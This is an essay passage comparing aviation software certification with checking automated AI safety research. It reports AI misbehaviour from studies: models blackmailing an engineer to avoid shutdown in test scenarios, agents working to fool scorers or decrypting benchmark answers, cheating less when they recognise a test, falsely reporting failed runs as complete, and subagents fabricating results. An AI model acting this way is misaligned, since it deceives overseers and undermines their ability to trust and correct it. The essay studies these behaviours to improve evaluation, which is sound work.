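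Researchers mostly fall back on expert judgement, and experts often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Adding reviewers reduces this kind of error. If reviewers err independently, the average of nine scores has a third of the standard deviation of a single score.

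Adding reviewers does not help with errors that all of them share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses mainly on such errors. It discusses "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is measuring whether a very advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend. Researchers cannot safely test this by putting the system where it could do serious harm, so they have to measure a proxy such as honesty and judge how well it represents what they care about.

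These difficulties affect some kinds of safety research more than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argued that some kinds are much easier to evaluate, and he was most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment, formal methods or both. The claim about false test reports belongs in this group. The question about unchecked behaviour only partly does, because experiments can show what the agent did only in situations researchers thought of.

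### Results that nobody asked for

RAISE_PANELS, the spoiler routine without a requirement, was a fault because it gave the aircraft a behaviour nobody had assessed. In research, however, an unrequested result may be the most valuable one.

One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to find out, among other things, whether changing a language model's personality traits also changed behaviour it had not been trained on. Earlier work on "emergent misalignment" had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. In the agent's experiment, the model picked up the style of a misaligned model but did not take misaligned actions. A pass-or-fail check would have recorded only that the traits did not transfer. The expert who reviewed the paper listed the agent's finding among its few strengths because it was unexpected.

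The same expert suspected that the agent could not produce the bad behaviour because its data sets were small. The surprising result may therefore be a discovery or the product of a badly run experiment, and the paper could not establish which.

Code like RAISE_PANELS may stay once it has a requirement and a safety assessment, and the same rule suits surprising results. A research team can keep such a result as exploratory and confirm it on new data before anyone relies on it. The team should have to report every run, but it should not be penalized for finding something outside the plan. Otherwise agents would have a reason to ignore anomalies, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that agents already explore a narrower range of questions than people do. Of the six conditions, this one is the easiest to do without.

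### Training for the test

Training changes an AI model to suit whatever its developers measure, whereas avionics code does not change to suit its tests, though a team can write tests just to raise a coverage figure.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained models on cases resembling one of its safety tests. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

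Training on cases like the test, however, brought no improvement on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, received this kind of training. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

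Another data set, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the model as much on the test as training on 85 million tokens of lookalike scenarios. The model trained on the conversations also did better on an audit, a difference that could not be seen from the test results alone.

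This exposes a weakness in the acceptance plan for false test reports. The plan hides the 3,000 tasks from the team, but the team can guess what they are like and train on thousands of similar ones. The team would then pass without cheating, and the claim would be true of tasks like those in the test. The company would go wrong only if it relied on the claim for a different kind of work. To prevent this, the evaluator has to keep a whole type of situation secret, as Chen and colleagues did when they hid one benchmark from their agents.

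AI agents may also try to raise their scores on their own initiative. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety group, found that OpenAI agents under evaluation had put sustained effort into learning how they were scored and getting the scorer to accept cheats (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would not remove the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found, which came from the developers' choice of training data and not from cheating by the model.

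The obvious defence is to hide the criteria and keep changing them, but this has several drawbacks, one of which is that secrets leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers reach the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

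Hidden tests also wear out with use, through the selection bias that Chen and colleagues warned about. Suppose that 150 training methods would each produce a model that answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly. On a hidden test of 200 questions, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

If the methods' scores vary independently, the best of the 150 will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, at about 78.5%. Testing the winner on 200 new questions corrects for this, but the evaluator needs 200 more each time the team comes back with an improved method.

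Keeping the grading criteria secret can also make good work harder. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents exactly how reviewers would grade them, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible and partly because an agent that does not know the goal may do worse. Aviation applicants know every objective in advance for a similar reason. A sensible compromise is to publish the criteria and hide the cases, as the plan for false test reports does, and to add some hidden cases of a kind the team would not expect.

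### Behaving differently in tests

Flight software gives the same output for the same readings, whether they come from a test rig or an aircraft. Regulators in other industries have learned not to assume that a product behaves the same in a test as in use. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

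Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can pick up similar behaviour without anyone intending it. They often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, guess its purpose, and occasionally change what they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

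The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was about. In a follow-up experiment, telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

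In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single task and a few days' work.

The two findings seem to conflict, but both fit the idea that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen saw no effect from merely mentioning a test, while the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Differences between the models could also explain the results.

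A fivefold difference like this would be serious for certification. If the coding agent gave false reports one-fifth as often when it recognised a test, it could stay within a 0.1% limit in testing and still have a rate of 0.5% in use.

Evaluators can measure behaviour in use, as the emissions researchers did. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real use directly, and a company could require the two to agree within a stated margin. This works for common decisions, such as how an agent responds to a warning. But many of the situations that safety researchers worry about most are too rare or too dangerous to have occurred in ordinary use, so there are no real results to compare with the tests.

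### Failures that nobody sees

When an aircraft crashes, everyone knows that something failed, and investigators usually find out what. A wrong research result may produce no visible failure. Suppose the agents conclude that the coding agent behaves well when unchecked, and the company stops checking it. If nothing seems to go wrong for six months, the conclusion may be right, or the company may be missing problems that the checks would have revealed.

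*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes this argument about the most extreme case. Developers who want a more capable system can try an idea and see whether it works, but nobody can test a method for controlling a superintelligent system by releasing a misaligned one and learning from the catastrophe. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, and that its researchers can try again after a failure.

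Even simple failures can be hard to notice from an agent's final message. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study that ran ten models from different developers in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Of 849 failed runs, 641 (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete.

Investigation of AI behaviour is also less mature than air accident investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the forum version of the METR report, objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. They also had to analyse the transcripts with a model that was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Air accident investigators rarely have to ask the manufacturer for access to the aircraft or use the aircraft's own computers to interpret the wreckage.

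One product also resembles the next less closely. In peralice's experiment, the line about a benchmark reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who concluded from this that such hints do not matter would have been wrong about the next version.

There are partial remedies. A company can plant faults in its own research and count how many its reviewers catch, which creates visible failures without harm. It can keep checking a random sample of the coding agent's work after it stops checking the rest. It can also repeat important experiments on each new model instead of carrying old conclusions forward. These methods detect the kinds of failure that someone has thought to plant or look for.

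### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows how research can fail even when every program runs correctly. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights. The other was how to detect that a prior-fitted network, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time.

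The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the results on a NeurIPS review form, which requires scores and written reasons for quality, clarity, significance and originality. On the overall scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1, both of which mean rejection.

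The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. One remarked in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. That remark could reflect bias, but most of the faults they listed are specific enough for others to check.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The agent also supplied a script to reproduce every result. An auditor who traced the numbers to the logs and reran the code would probably have had few objections.

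Criteria written in advance would have worked better than that, but still not well enough. The brief for the detector required it to exploit the special features of prior-fitted networks. The agent delivered a detector that would work with any model and argued that the special features were no help, so it clearly did not meet the brief. The brief for the personality question required a method, some evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test on untrained behaviour. The agent delivered something for each requirement and could have passed on a literal reading.

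| Fault | Could criteria fixed in advance have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Yes. A program could check this. |
| The detector did not depend on the special features of the model | Yes. The brief asked for this. |
| Most tests of the detector used artificial changes to the data | Yes, if someone had thought to require real ones. |
| The agent picked the personality traits by hand | Partly. The brief could have imposed a standard list, but choosing the traits was part of the research. |
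| The measure of a trait counted words typical of the training text, so it may have been circular | Only in general terms, because nobody knew which measure the agent would invent. |
| The agent concluded from a handful of failed attempts that no attempt could work | Only in general terms, because nobody had planned for a negative result. |
| The findings were of little use | No. |

The faults near the bottom contributed most to the papers' failure. An AI reviewer raised many of them even though it saw only the finished paper and the review form. It objected to the hand-picked traits and pointed out that the failure of six statistics did not prove that all statistics would fail. It never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer.

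In certification, a developer cannot close a serious finding by rewording the document, because someone else decides whether the problem is fixed. These agents decided for themselves. They also had a rule against starting to write in the first 48 hours, but one of their own subagents could waive it, and the personality agent ended its exploration after about five hours. The detector agent had rejected all its ideas within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. If it had been required to send its change of goal to the original authors, as avionics teams send derived requirements to safety engineers, they could have objected to the "huge leap" in its reasoning while it still had time to try something else. Staged reviews by people who could send work back would probably have helped more than longer lists of criteria.

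Two questions are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. A repeat of the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but newer models may do better. The evidence for AI reviewers is also incomplete because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

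### Arguments in place of tests

An assurance case can be used for claims that don't fit any fixed list of criteria. The detector agent would have had to defend the step from "these attempts failed" to "no attempt can work". An assurance case can also include reasons why a question is worth asking, which a trace matrix has no place for.

An assurance case does not supply a missing oracle, so someone still has to judge whether its argument succeeds. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion, so good writing is very weak evidence that the conclusion is true. A company could ask other agents to write the best case against the claim, but they may overlook the same things as the agent that argued for it. Assurance cases are therefore most useful for showing which parts of a conclusion have been tested and which rest on judgement.

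Suppose the company wants to stop checking the coding agent's work, and its agents write the following case. The last column gives invented figures for reviewers' confidence in each premise.

| Premise | How to check it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cut no corners in 3,000 unchecked tasks | Recount from the logs and rerun | 99% |
| An automatic monitor catches at least 95% of planted shortcuts | Test with new planted shortcuts | 99% |
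| The agent did not behave better because it recognised a test | Compare with real use where possible | 90% |
| The tasks cover the situations in which a shortcut would do harm | Expert judgement | 70% |
| No other kind of misbehaviour makes it unsafe to stop checking | Expert judgement | 70% |

If the conclusion needs all five premises and they are independent, confidence in the whole is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 43%

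### Whether hard questions can be split up

In this example, if reviewers became completely certain of the first two premises, confidence in the conclusion would rise only from 43% to 44%. Raising one of the last two from 70% to 80% would take it to 49%. Some people would take this as proof that the comparison with aviation fails for the research that matters most, because certification methods improve the parts that were already strong, while the conclusion depends on what the tests left out. Aviation's record gives this argument some support, since its most serious software failures came from wrong requirements that passed every later check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that deciding which research directions to pursue is a fuzzy task, so splitting the work into parts creates more decisions that are hard to check.

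The opposing view is that researchers can keep turning matters of judgement into things they can test. The third premise was once a matter of opinion, and experiments like those of Hsu and Arnesen now provide some measurements. A reliable way to read a model's internal workings might make part of the fifth premise measurable too. Carlsmith proposes a version of this plan, in which AI does a huge amount of the research that people can check and the results are used to help automate the rest safely. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives the plan modest support, because its AI reviewers raised several faults that no criterion written in advance would have covered.

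The disagreement is largely about whether checkable work can establish the last premises, and the answer probably differs between them. Researchers can make progress on whether a set of tasks covers real use by sampling real tasks. Checking that nothing else could go wrong has no natural end, and engineers have never been able to prove this for aircraft either. They accept the claim partly because decades of flying have exposed many of the possible failures, and AI developers do not yet have a comparable record.

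Checking may also become the limiting factor before anyone settles the argument. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Splitting a question into parts creates more items to check, although programs can check many of them.

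Researchers could test part of the disagreement by collecting safety arguments with known flaws and giving some reviewers each argument whole and others the same argument split into premises. The flaws would have to include irrelevant tests and missing premises as well as wrong numbers. If splitting helped reviewers find only the wrong numbers, the result would favour the pessimists. If it also helped them notice missing premises, companies would have a reason to use it for their most important safety decisions.
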